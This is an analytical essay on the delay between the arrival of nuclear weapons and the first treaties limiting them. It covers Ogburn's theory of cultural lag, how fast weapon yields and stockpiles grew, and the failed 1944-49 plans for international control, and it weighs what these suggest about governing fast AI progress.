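# Governance lag after the arrival of nuclear weapons, and what it suggests for fast AI

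## What governance lag means, and the argument drawn from nuclear history

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in Berlin in December 1938. On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb, and in November 1952 it tested the first hydrogen bomb. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first treaty devoted to limiting nuclear tests. The bombing of Hiroshima came six years and eight months after the discovery of fission, and the treaty followed eighteen years later.

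Governance lag is the time between a dangerous capability's arrival and a rule or institution that limits it. Debates about governing artificial intelligence (AI) often refer to the nuclear case, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. One such lesson is that a technology can advance faster than the institutions meant to govern it, which makes fast AI progress dangerous.

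### The weapons and their material

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. When a neutron splits a nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out and can split other nuclei. In a large and dense enough mass, each round of splitting is bigger than the last, and the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or the explosive energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

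In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion compresses and heats a separate charge of light elements, chiefly forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, along with neutrons that cause more fission. Fission bombs have a practical size limit because too much fissile material in one place starts reacting prematurely. Fusion fuel doesn't have this problem, so designers can keep adding it to reach yields of megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. The device tested in November 1952 yielded about ten megatons.

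Both weapons require fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and raising that share takes large plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a bomb-maker needs reactors to produce it and chemical plants to separate it. The scale of these facilities matters for governance because large plants are hard to hide. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), an early book on nuclear strategy, reported that scientists who considered the problem of concealment were far less pessimistic about inspection than those who focused on its technical difficulties.

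### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn named the idea that rules trail behind technology, though Brinkman and Brinkman (1997) credit the economist Thorstein Veblen with using it too. In *Social Change*, Ogburn (1922) distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines, raw materials) from adaptive culture, meaning the customs, laws and governments through which people adjust to material things. In modern times the material side usually changes first. The adaptive side follows, sometimes many years later, and in the meantime the two fit together badly. Ogburn called this delay a cultural lag. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, quotes his broader 1957 definition, in which a lag occurs whenever one of two connected parts of culture changes sooner or further than the other and leaves them less well adjusted than before.

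Ogburn's first illustration was forests. When American settlers were few and trees were many, clearing the land freely made sense. Population and industry then grew and the forests shrank, but the cutting went on as before. Ogburn dated the turn to conservation to about 1904, when a national congress on the subject met. He could look up that date, but he had to judge for himself when Americans *should* have started conserving. He settled on roughly the 1870s, which gave a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

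Ogburn also set out how to test for a lag. Before measuring it, the investigator describes the old conditions and their rules, then the new conditions and their rules, and shows that the old rules fit the new conditions worse than the new rules do. Ogburn tried this on industrial accidents and the laws that the states eventually passed to compensate the injured. By one estimate he used, such accidents killed around 25,000 American workers in 1913. He was mostly unable to measure the lag precisely. Godin gives his reasons: adjustment comes in degrees, many changes are gradual, and it is hard to say where the adaptive culture begins and ends.

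Ogburn allowed that a society could work out its rules before a technology arrived, though he thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. He also did not regard every delay as harmful. In 1933 he and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan estimated a median of 33 years between the origin of an invention and its readiness for commerce, and in 1937 Ogburn described the long interval between first development and full use as time for study and planning. The interval between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima was about a fifth of that median. The comparison is rough, since a wartime weapon does not have to find a market and the intervals in the 1933 estimate ranged from two years to several hundred, but it suggests that the bomb left much less time for planning than usual.

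Ogburn applied his sociology to the new weapon within months, in "Sociology and the Atom," published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in January 1946. Swarthmore College's bibliography, *William F. Ogburn*, lists a separate work from the same year called *The Politics of Atomic Energy*. Otis Dudley Duncan, in the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* (1959), counted the article among those in which Ogburn speculated boldly and argued by deduction where data were scarce. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had already called for "new political thinking" in *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), twelve days after Hiroshima. According to Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, atomic power briefly revived the concept of cultural lag while its theoretical weaknesses were becoming apparent.

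The standard criticism is that the word "lag" assumes a correct adjustment, which somebody has to judge. Ogburn's date for the forests depends on such a judgment. *Sociology and Scientism* (Bannister, 1988) recounts that as early as the 1930s fellow sociologists, usually to his left, doubted that the concept was neutral about values. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, offer nuclear weapons as a pressing example of lag, but object that when two parts of a culture stop fitting together, one is not necessarily behind. People might prefer to slow the technology down instead of adapting to it. Briggle and Mitcham see that choice as a decision about what kind of society is worth having, which no technical measure of "catching up" can settle. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, goes furthest and rejects the hypothesis as unmeasurable and unfalsifiable.

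American public life after Hiroshima illustrates the difficulty. Time's *The Rooster* observed that speakers who began a sentence with "in the atomic age we must" tended to finish it with whatever they had believed before the bomb. General Marshall saw the bomb as an argument for large ground forces. General Arnold pointed out that an aircraft had delivered the first one, and Admiral Nimitz thought it had made sea power more important. All three could agree that policy was out of date while disagreeing completely about how to update it.

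Counting the years between two dated events avoids much of this trouble. The date on which rivals signed a treaty is on record, and one can measure the delay without claiming that the treaty was the right one. Choosing the events still requires judgement, however. The 1963 treaty came eighteen years after the first use of a fission bomb but less than eleven years after the first thermonuclear test, and either is a reasonable starting point. Governments can also agree quickly on a useless rule, so a short lag does not prove good governance.

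### Three lags and a formula

Governments can produce a plan long before they produce a treaty, and a treaty long before they give up any weapons. A single figure for the governance lag would leave out these differences, so it helps to measure the time from the capability's arrival to each step separately.

| Measure | What ends it | Fission bomb, counted from August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal lag | The first serious official plan for governing the capability | Under a year |
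| Agreement lag | The first binding agreement between rivals about it | 18 years |
| Limitation lag | A binding limit on the weapons themselves, not only on testing or spread | Nearly 27 years |

The eighteen-year figure excludes the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on a continent with no permanent population. Including it would shorten the agreement lag to fourteen years. Either way, the agreement lag is much longer than the proposal lag. American officials quickly drew up a scheme for international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under an international body with powers over states, but rivals took much longer to agree to anything. A proposal lag can even be negative if officials finish a plan before the capability exists, a possibility Ogburn allowed for.

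Years alone do not show how much a technology changed while it went without rules. Ogburn thought that inventions accumulate like money at compound interest, with each addition to the stock making further additions easier. Critics have disputed his curve ever since, but the arithmetic of compound growth is useful for any quantity that does grow in this way. The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and

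doublings during a lag = lag ÷ doubling time.

If a quantity doubles every T years and governance lags by L years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power L/T before a rule exists. With a doubling time of two years and a lag of eighteen years, it doubles nine times, which is growth by a factor of 512. If the doubling time were six months, governments would have to act within four and a half years to keep the growth to nine doublings. If they still took eighteen years, there would be 36 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 69 billion. No stockpile of physical things could grow that much, because it would reach some other limit first.

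The core worry about fast technologies is that the same number of years can contain far more change. The formula holds only while the doubling time stays constant. Where growth is uneven, one has to count doublings from the actual figures, so a stockpile that rises from 100 weapons to 1,600 has doubled four times whatever path it took. The number of doublings also depends on what one counts, since the number of warheads, their combined yield and the yield of the largest bomb can all grow at different rates. Some doublings add less to the danger than others. Once a country has enough weapons to destroy its rival's cities, another doubling may change little. The formula also treats the lag and the doubling time as independent, and they may not be. Alarm at a fast-moving technology might push governments to act sooner, or its pace might leave them unable to settle on a response.

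### The argument in five premises

The argument from nuclear history to fast AI has five premises:

1. Nuclear capability arrived abruptly and grew fast.
2. Binding governance came much later.
3. The speed was a substantial cause of the delay.
4. The delay raised the chance of catastrophe.
5. AI resembles the nuclear case in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: fast AI progress raises the risk of every kind of AI catastrophe, because it leaves less time to respond.

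Premises 1 and 2 concern dates and quantities, and the dates already given make premise 2 hard to dispute. The argument depends on every premise, so confidence in it can be no higher than confidence in its weakest premise. Most of the doubt concerns the last three. The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails.

Premise 3 is the first real crux. A long delay after a fast arrival is consistent with speed having caused the delay, but also with something else having caused it. The political scientist Frederick Dunn described a rival cause in the introduction to the book by Brodie and colleagues. No power stood above the states, so any control of atomic weapons had to rest on voluntary agreement. A state that secretly broke such an agreement could impose its will on those that kept it, and it would gain more if more states kept it. That problem would have been just as hard if physicists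 had taken forty years to build the bomb. Dunn did remark that the scientists had squeezed perhaps several decades of work into a very short time, and that political analysts found their ordinary tools of little use on the result, which gives premise 3 some support. But when he discussed speed as an obstacle to control, he meant the speed of an atomic *attack*, which could be over before an international body had decided what to do, even if the bomb had been developed slowly.

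Premise 4 is about what might have happened, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. It depends on how likely a catastrophe was in the years without rules and how much earlier rules would have reduced that likelihood. They might not have reduced it. Dunn noted that recent critics of the Washington Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of navies, complained less that it had failed than that its parties had mostly complied with it.

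Premise 5 depends on whether dangerous AI capabilities grow quickly, whether limiting them requires the consent of rivals, and whether the danger grows while everyone waits. It does not require AI to be like a bomb in other ways. The critics whom Hatz reviews point out that AI has uses across the economy, that it is hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the development, but the premise does not depend on these differences.

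The conclusion covers every kind of catastrophe because responding to any danger takes time, whether it comes from terrorists misusing AI, an accident, a war between competing states, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. People have to notice the problem, work out what to do and get others to cooperate. Covering every kind of catastrophe makes the argument attractive to people who disagree about which one to fear most, but it also makes the conclusion easier to refute than it needs to be. If faster progress made even one kind less likely, say by giving defenders better tools against cyberattacks, the conclusion would be false, though fast progress might still be dangerous overall.

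## How suddenly nuclear weapons arrived and how fast they grew

According to premise 1, nuclear capability arrived abruptly and then grew fast. People may call a technology abrupt because a technical measure jumps far above its earlier trend (a discontinuity), because a capability grows quickly once it exists, or because it surprises the people who have to respond to it. Each of these needs its own evidence, since governments can prepare for a jump they see coming, and a gradual change can still surprise a legislature that nobody has told about it.

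### The jump in explosive power

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by the research group AI Impacts, is one of a series of case studies that looked for abrupt progress in past technologies. It compares explosives by TNT equivalent per kilogram, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. The figures come from an online history of explosives and a comparison table on Wikipedia. The earliest entry is gunpowder, at about 0.5 around the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the bomb, reached about 1.85 in 1942. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, reached about 4,500.

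AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses a jump in years by calculating how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new level, then subtracting the time that actually passed. In its example, a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year reaches 800 with a new invention. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

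AI Impacts assumed exponential growth for explosives. A rise from 0.5 to 1.85 over 1,142 years is one doubling about every 605 years. The atomic bomb brought the figure from 1.85 to 4,500 in three years. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken a little over eleven doublings, or about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to about 7,000.

The exact figure is unreliable because it rests on a handful of data points and a trend that can't plausibly be extended for seven millennia. The overall conclusion is more reliable, since the researchers still got more than 3,000 years when they used a straight-line trend or left out the gunpowder point. They also counted the weight of the whole bomb for nuclear weapons but only the explosive material for conventional ones, which makes the jump look smaller than it was.

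*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the wider project, lists nuclear weapons among ten events that clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its trend. The researchers examined 37 trends, but they picked many of them because they expected to find jumps, so the list gives little idea of how often technologies jump. This does not weaken the finding about nuclear weapons.

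Nuclear weapons brought no jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, building one more Fat Man cost about $335 million, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost around $10,400 a ton. Dividing the full cost of the Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 a ton. AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The price of a Fat Man comes from a remark by the pilot who dropped it, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that there was no jump per dollar, but adds that a nuclear attack needed only one bomber, which may have made it cheaper once delivery is included.

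A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, another AI Impacts post, objected that anyone who tries enough measures will find one that rose smoothly. The choice of measure should depend on the question, and for governance, power per kilogram seems more relevant than cost because it determines how much damage one aircraft can do. Air forces could already destroy cities with conventional bombs. By Ord's figures, the raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, compared with 70,000 immediate deaths at Hiroshima and 140,000 within five months. But the Tokyo raid took a large fleet of bombers, whereas after Hiroshima a city could be destroyed even if its defences stopped nearly every aircraft.

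As workers add fissile material to a pile, little happens until it reaches critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs much faster than they can act. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argues that this threshold explains almost none of the historical jump in explosive power, since older explosives relied on chain reactions too. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no natural energy source falls in between.

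Grace argues that progress would have been abrupt even without the threshold that ruled out small, feeble nuclear weapons. Nobody knew that fissile uranium had to be concentrated until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first explosion. If nuclear weapons had strengthened steadily throughout those years, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Writers on AI such as Eliezer Yudkowsky have compared a nuclear pile to an AI that improves itself ever faster. That comparison rests on how a single pile behaves, so the 7,000-year jump in explosives gives no particular reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

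*Observed patterns* notes that the first version of a new technology is normally poor, and the first nuclear weapon is the clearest exception it found. The Manhattan Project had to make a usable weapon quickly and secretly from very scarce material, so it solved many practical problems before it tested anything. A commenter replied that the scarcity of material and the physics of critical mass made a weaker test device pointless anyway. Under either explanation, governments never had a weak early model on which to try out rules.

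### Six and a half years from fission to the bomb

Ord divides what the bomb required into basic ideas, a major political commitment, and the development work itself. The basic ideas were fission and the chain reaction. Physicists had been splitting uranium in the laboratory since 1934, but took four years to realise it. Once they understood fission, the chain reaction was an easy next step. Before fission was discovered, only the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. By late April, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

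Political commitment took longer. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and in October the government set up a Uranium Committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. The American programme spent only $15 million over the next three years. In July 1941 British scientists completed the MAUD report, a study of how to build a uranium bomb, and sent it to the United States. Lyman Briggs, who headed the committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and together they pressed Washington to act.

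In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, and it gained a high priority for supplies. Over the next three years the United States spent about $1.8 billion on it, roughly 120 times as much as in the previous three years. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans.

A bomb could be made from uranium or plutonium. A uranium bomb was simple to design, but separating the right kind of uranium took the largest industrial project yet attempted. Plutonium was cheaper to make, but it would explode properly only if the bomb squeezed it from all sides, a technique called implosion that was extremely hard to get right. The United States pursued both and used one bomb of each type within three days of each other.

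The speed of the project depended on decisions as well as physics. An earlier commitment might have produced a bomb sooner. Ord thinks the United States would probably not have finished during the war without British help, and the other wartime programmes show how easily the work could stall. German physicists wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their supply. Soviet physicists tried only reactor designs that mixed uranium uniformly with other material, so they thought a reactor needed enriched uranium until they learned otherwise through espionage in 1943. The bomb arrived quickly because the United States, a rich country at war, was willing to pay for every promising method at once, and the whole American effort still cost no more than nine days of the country's war spending.

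### How fast the weapons grew

The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, according to *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons*, an American government fact sheet. Mike, the hydrogen bomb test of November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, about 693 times as much. That is 9.4 doublings in 87 months, or one about every nine months. Ord uses 13 kilotons for Hiroshima, which hardly changes the doubling time.

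A doubling time calculated from two points can make growth look smoother than it was. Much of this rise came from switching from fission to fusion, and Mike was a test device too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The designers also did not fully control the growth. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield five megatons and got about fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. No later American test was larger. The Soviet Union's biggest bomb, tested in 1961, yielded 50 megatons, only a little over two doublings above Mike after nine years.

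The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 13 warheads in the American stockpile in 1947 and 12,298 in 1959. The stockpile grew by a factor of 946 in twelve years, doubling about every 15 months on average.

The U.S. Department of Energy's current figures, in *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), are consistent with that series. The yearly totals begin at 25,540 in 1962, a plausible next step from 22,229 in 1961, and officials still refer to the 1993 release for earlier years. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Scott Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher counts, with 32 warheads in 1947 and 15,468 in 1959. His series implies a doubling time of about 16 months, so his higher counts barely change the growth rate.

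The stockpile's combined yield grew fastest of all as hydrogen bombs entered service. It rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to 17,546 in 1957, doubling about every six months. It peaked in 1960 at 20,491 megatons, equal to about 1.4 million Hiroshima bombs. A year later it had dropped by almost half, although the United States had added about 3,600 warheads, because the average warhead's yield had fallen from 1.1 megatons to about half a megaton.

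| What grew | Start | End | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, from the Hiroshima bomb to the Mike test | 15 kilotons (1945) | 10.4 megatons (1952) | 9.4 | 9 months |
| TNT equivalent per kilogram, best weapon | 4,500 (1945) | 5 million (1960) | 10.1 | 18 months |
| American warheads | 13 (1947) | 12,298 (1959) | 9.9 | 15 months |
| Combined yield of American warheads | 73 megatons (1953) | 17,546 megatons (1957) | 7.9 | 6 months |

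According to Grace's figures, TNT equivalent per kilogram took about six centuries to double before 1945. The bomb abruptly raised it above that trend, and for the next fifteen years it doubled every year and a half.

The measured growth rate depends on the years chosen. The American stockpile doubled every eight months from 1947 to 1950, when it was very small, and every twenty months from 1950 to 1959. It doubled once more by 1962 and has not doubled since. Between 1945 and 1963, the year of the first treaty on testing, it grew from two warheads to 28,133, or nearly fourteen doublings. Starting from the nine warheads of 1946 gives fewer than twelve. Either way, the weapons that diplomats were discussing in 1963 were far more numerous and powerful than those of 1945.

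In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the historian Robert Norris (2013) attributes this growth to rivalry between the armed services, a belief that technical superiority would bring security, and an idea of deterrence broad enough to justify almost any weapon. In the mid-1950s, an Army general told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. In 1960, American factories built at least 7,178, or about twenty a day. Norris considers the official targets arbitrary, whatever their size. If he is right, the doubling times reflect the politics of the arms race as much as any natural pace of the technology.

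### From hours of warning to minutes

In 1945 the only way to deliver a nuclear weapon was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own fission bomb in 1949, and in August 1957 it successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). According to Grace, the fastest time a weapon could travel between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Warning time is shorter than flight time, because a defender first has to detect the attack and decide that it is real. A leader who might have had hours to respond to bombers would have half an hour at most to respond to missiles.

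Gartner lists six American ICBMs in 1959 and 627 in 1963, a doubling about every seven months. The shorter warning time changed the military's daily operations. According to Norris, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock until 1968, and then kept about a third of its strategic bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes.

Only twelve years after Hiroshima, the intercontinental missile made possible the kind of rapid attack Dunn had feared. It was also a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' method. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and one that can cross the Atlantic must travel far faster than an aircraft. Grace points out that someone following rocket progress could have predicted the jump.

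### Who saw the bomb coming

A few people also foresaw the bomb. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech and within days thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He had read H. G. Wells's 1913 novel *The World Set Free*, which featured atomic weapons, and understood what his idea might lead to. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Szilard's idea came with almost twelve years of notice before the first bomb.

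Others besides Szilard soon knew of the possibility. On 29 April 1939, the *New York Times* published an article about the prospect of huge fission explosions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), scientists around the world knew by the start of the Second World War that a bomb was possible in theory.

Knowing that something is possible in theory gives little warning, however. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a critical mass would take 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a casing to reflect neutrons. Niels Bohr said that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. A careful reader of the published science could reasonably have stopped worrying. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated in a secret memorandum to the British government that a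 pound or two of the right kind of uranium might be enough. Their estimate was too low, since the Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms, but it made a bomb look practical.

Szilard persuaded several colleagues to withhold their results, and the American government later restricted publication systematically. The secrecy did not keep out the Soviet Union, the rival with which it would matter most to negotiate. According to Ord, Soviet physicists noticed in 1940 that prominent names were vanishing from the journals, and a spy in London sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about when American scientists learned of its contents. Roosevelt confined nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the project's scientists not to discuss policy, though Bohr did take his concerns about a postwar arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in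 1944. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

Most legislators and diplomats, like the public, had almost no notice of the bomb. The US government published the Smyth Report, a technical account of the project, on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute much of the uncertainty in the debate that followed to how suddenly the bomb became known. Insiders had years of notice, but this did little to prepare the institutions that would have to debate, negotiate and ratify any agreement.

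Their surprise is evidence that the bomb arrived abruptly, but it is poor evidence about the effects of fast progress. If the Manhattan Project had taken twenty years in complete secrecy, its unveiling would have been just as sudden. Congress and foreign governments would have had three years to think if the project's leaders had consulted them in 1942, even with the physics advancing at the same pace. Secrecy also hid much of the stockpile's later growth. The American government did not release its yearly warhead totals for 1949 to 1961 until December 1993, so during the years of fastest growth the public could argue about the arms race without knowing how large the American stockpile was.

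## Plans for international control that produced no agreement, 1944 to 1949

The long delay in premise 2 occurred despite early plans for international control. Scientists and officials began proposing it more than a year before the bombing of Hiroshima, and within a year after the bombing, the United States and the Soviet Union had both put formal plans before the United Nations. The talks went on until 1949 and produced three reports but no agreement.

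### Proposals made before Hiroshima

Roosevelt and Vannevar Bush discussed "after-war control" in October 1941 but did not pursue it, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The few officials who knew about the project were mainly concerned with whether the bomb would work.

Niels Bohr learned of the Allied bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, and in 1944 he took a proposal to Churchill and Roosevelt. In a memorandum that July, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security" unless nations agreed in time to control the new materials. He wanted the Americans and British to consult the Soviet Union while all three were still allies, since he expected talks about a shared danger to build trust on other matters.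 In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he wrote that every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, would have to be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would adjust the rules as the technology changed.

Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down when they met in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. The first point of the note they agreed there, *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (Churchill, 1944), was that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to an international agreement, "is not accepted". Churchill thought Bohr had come close to a crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

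Twelve days later Bush and James Conant, another senior science official, gave Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, a plan of their own. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely through an international organisation, which would have access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military facility in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the plan to Roosevelt.

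If the Bush-Conant plan counts as the first serious official plan, the proposal lag was negative, because the plan came about ten months before the weapons arrived. It came from two of the officials in charge of wartime science and named an inspecting body, so it was more than a general warning. But it gave little detail, and the president never saw it. Under a stricter definition that counts only plans the government adopted, the lag was a few months.

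Stimson took up the subject again with the new president, Harry Truman, in April 1945. He wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945) that it was practically certain the United States could not remain the only country able to build the bomb. In May he formed a group of top officials, the Interim Committee, to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. Its members disagreed about almost everything that mattered for control, including how long the American lead would last. They tentatively settled on keeping nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements with the Soviet Union. In June they advised Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb and suggested that he might propose later talks. At the Potsdam Conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, though Stalin already knew about the bomb from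 his spies.

Planning resumed after the war. In November 1945 Bush gave James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, a plan in three stages: sharing basic science, then holding inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes adopted a modified version and took it to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line but changed his mind after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations.

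### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to prepare an American position. Acheson's committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the five, taught the others the physics and wrote most of the draft. They finished it in March, seven months after Hiroshima.

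The plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) starts from the difficulty of inspecting nations that promise not to build bombs but keep their own uranium mines and reactors. Inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful plant was secretly serving an unlawful purpose. The consultants thought that no inspection force could do this reliably, and that such a force would have trouble attracting people good enough to try.

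*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries, the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium. Nations could still do most research and run less dangerous reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority. This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If a government opened a uranium mine, inspectors would not need to establish its motive, because the mine itself would be illegal. The report argued that a secret programme would require so many large and unusual operations, from the mine to the bomb, that nobody could hide them all.

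The Authority would also do its own research, even on atomic explosives. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change, and they wanted the Authority, which would set it, to know at least as much as any government. They hoped the Authority's scientists would do much of the inspecting during their ordinary work, by visiting laboratories and advising on reactor designs.

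A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory. To guard against this, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the other countries would have plants on their own territory to take over in response. The plan did not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb again, but it offered protection against surprise attack even if it collapsed, because turning captured plants into an arsenal would take time.

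One technical assumption was weak. The consultants believed the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium, making it useless for bombs but still usable for power. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience did not support it. Without denaturing, the licensed reactors would have been more dangerous, and the Authority would have had to watch them more closely.

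The handover would take years. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, because the rest of the plan depended on controlling raw materials. The United States would release information as each stage required it, and would eventually transfer its plants, fissile material and bombs. The plan did not require it to stop making bombs in the meantime. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme broke down at any point. They left the exact schedule to negotiators because they thought it would affect whether nations accepted the plan, but not whether the plan could work. They also left open whether the Authority would destroy the American bombs or keep them.

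The United Nations Charter, then less than a year old, gave no international body powers inside its members' territory comparable to those the State Department committee recommended. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's reception to the shock of the bomb and to the recent war, which had persuaded many people that ordinary politics had failed. They also find that much of the support was shallow. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

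### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and insisted on changes. He presented his version on 14 June 1946.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to bar countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it. He also asked for a survey of raw materials as the first step, which would have exposed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he left mining and refining to private industry, which the Authority would license and inspect. But Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, lists uranium mining among the operations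 the Authority would own.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. A treaty would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and within three months of its taking effect the parties would destroy all their bombs, which only the United States then had. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and oversee compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

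| Plan | Time from Hiroshima | First step | When the United States would give up its bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, July 1944 | 13 months before | Consult the Soviet Union | Not specified |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 10 months before | Exchange scientific information | Not specified |
| Bush, November 1945 | 3 months after | Exchange scientific information | At the end |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | 7 months after | Take control of uranium and thorium | At the end, on a schedule to be negotiated |
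| Baruch, June 1946 | 10 months after | Survey raw materials | Once controls were working |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | 10 months after | Ban atomic weapons | Within three months of the treaty's taking effect |

Baruch's public quarrel with the Soviet Union was mostly about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side suggested. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a United Nations vote would not settle that. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily back down.

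The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to disclose both its progress and its uranium at the start. If the United States then walked away, it would still have its bombs and would know more about where to target them. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. An American government that discovered a violation would have had to start building bombs again.

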